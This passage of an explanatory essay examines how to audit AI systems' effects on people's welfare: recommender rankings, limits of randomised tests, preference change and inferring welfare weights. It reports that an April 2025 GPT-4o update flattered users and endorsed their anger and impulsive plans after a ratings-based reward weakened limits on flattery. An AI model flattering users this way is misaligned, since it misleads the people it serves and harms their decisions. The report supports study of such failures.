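The study also ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but tended to do so by showing fewer posts from the other political side, which might have isolated people politically. Stated preferences are therefore a better guide than clicks in some respects, but they are still a proxy for what helps people. The people targeted by the hostile posts had no say in either ranking.

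### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of what went wrong, explains that the model's training combined several rewards and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

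The limits on release were checks before launch. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a randomised comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It later said it should have paid more attention to the testers, and that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

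The randomised comparison could measure only whether users liked the new version, and a larger one would have measured the same thing more precisely. Cheng and colleagues detected the harm of flattery because they also asked how willing people were to repair a relationship. OpenAI would have needed a similar measure to weigh against the ratings.

### Effects that short tests miss

Some harm takes time to appear. Jin and Egami cite an experiment in which generative AI without guardrails harmed the learning of high-school maths students. Counting only the problems students solved with the AI's help could have missed this. But people drop out of long studies, and developers may replace a model before the results arrive. Some follow-up is still practical. In the conspiracy experiment, the original researchers found that the average reduction in belief lasted at least two months.

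Randomised tests can also miss effects on people outside the treated group. Suppose a new recommender makes each of its users 1 point better off but worsens public debate, which costs everyone 3 points if all users have it and 1.5 points if half do. In a test on half of the users, both groups lose 1.5 points and the treated group gains 1. The treated group ends up 1 point ahead, so the new recommender looks better, although giving it to everybody would leave each person 2 points worse off. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising whole towns or schools instead of individuals. But this leaves fewer independent units to compare, which makes the results less precise, and researchers still have to collect data on people who never use the system.

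A system may also change the preferences that people use to judge it. Suppose a user gets 5 points of satisfaction from documentaries and 3 from angry political clips. After a month of mostly clips, the user gets 2 points from documentaries and 6 from clips. Switching to clips lowered the user's welfare from 5 to 3 under the original preferences but raised it from 2 to 6 under the new ones. A user surveyed at the end of the month would judge by the new preferences and report being satisfied.

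A trial can show that the system changed people's preferences, by comparing them with a control group, but it can't show which preferences should count. Always using the old ones would treat a person who learned to love opera as worse off, and always using the new ones would reward a system for making people easier to please. One compromise is to ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome, and later whether they still approve once they understand how the change came about. Some of the users who adopted conspiracy theories in the Claude conversations would probably have rejected the change beforehand but approved of it afterward, even knowing how it came about.

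### Which welfare function would justify a policy?

An auditor can also work backwards by asking what someone would have to value for a given policy to be the best choice. Rosenfeld and Xu show that training a system to make accurate predictions is equivalent to maximising a welfare function in which everyone counts equally and gains 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from an incorrect one. For a cancer test, this would mean that a missed cancer is no worse than a false alarm. Few doctors would accept that, which is a reason to change the objective.

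For the recommender with a cap of 4 complaints, the options are A, B and C, and the system picks C. Let w be the weight on group 1's welfare and 1 − w the weight on group 2's. Policy C is worth 8w − 2(1 − w), and B is worth 5. C is best only if w is at least 0.7, so a company that defended C on welfare grounds would have to count group 1 at least 2.3 times as much as group 2. If D were also available, w would have to be at least 0.875, which means counting group 1 at least seven times as much. E is worse than current practice under any positive weights, because it leaves both groups worse off.

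The same method can correct a mistaken impression of whom a programme favours. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. The programme gave priority to Indigenous households, but its choices implied a lower weight on their welfare than on that of other households. Indigenous households benefited more from the programme, so equal weights would have given them even higher priority.

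The answer depends on how welfare is measured and on which other policies the auditor considers possible. Many weights can also justify the same policy, as any w from 0.7 to 1 does for C. And the auditor can't infer anyone's intentions from the weights. The recommender picks C because of its proxy reward, which can happen without anyone at the company deciding that group 2 matters less. Group 2 can still use the calculation to make a specific claim to the company, which can then defend the weights, dispute the welfare estimates or change the policy.
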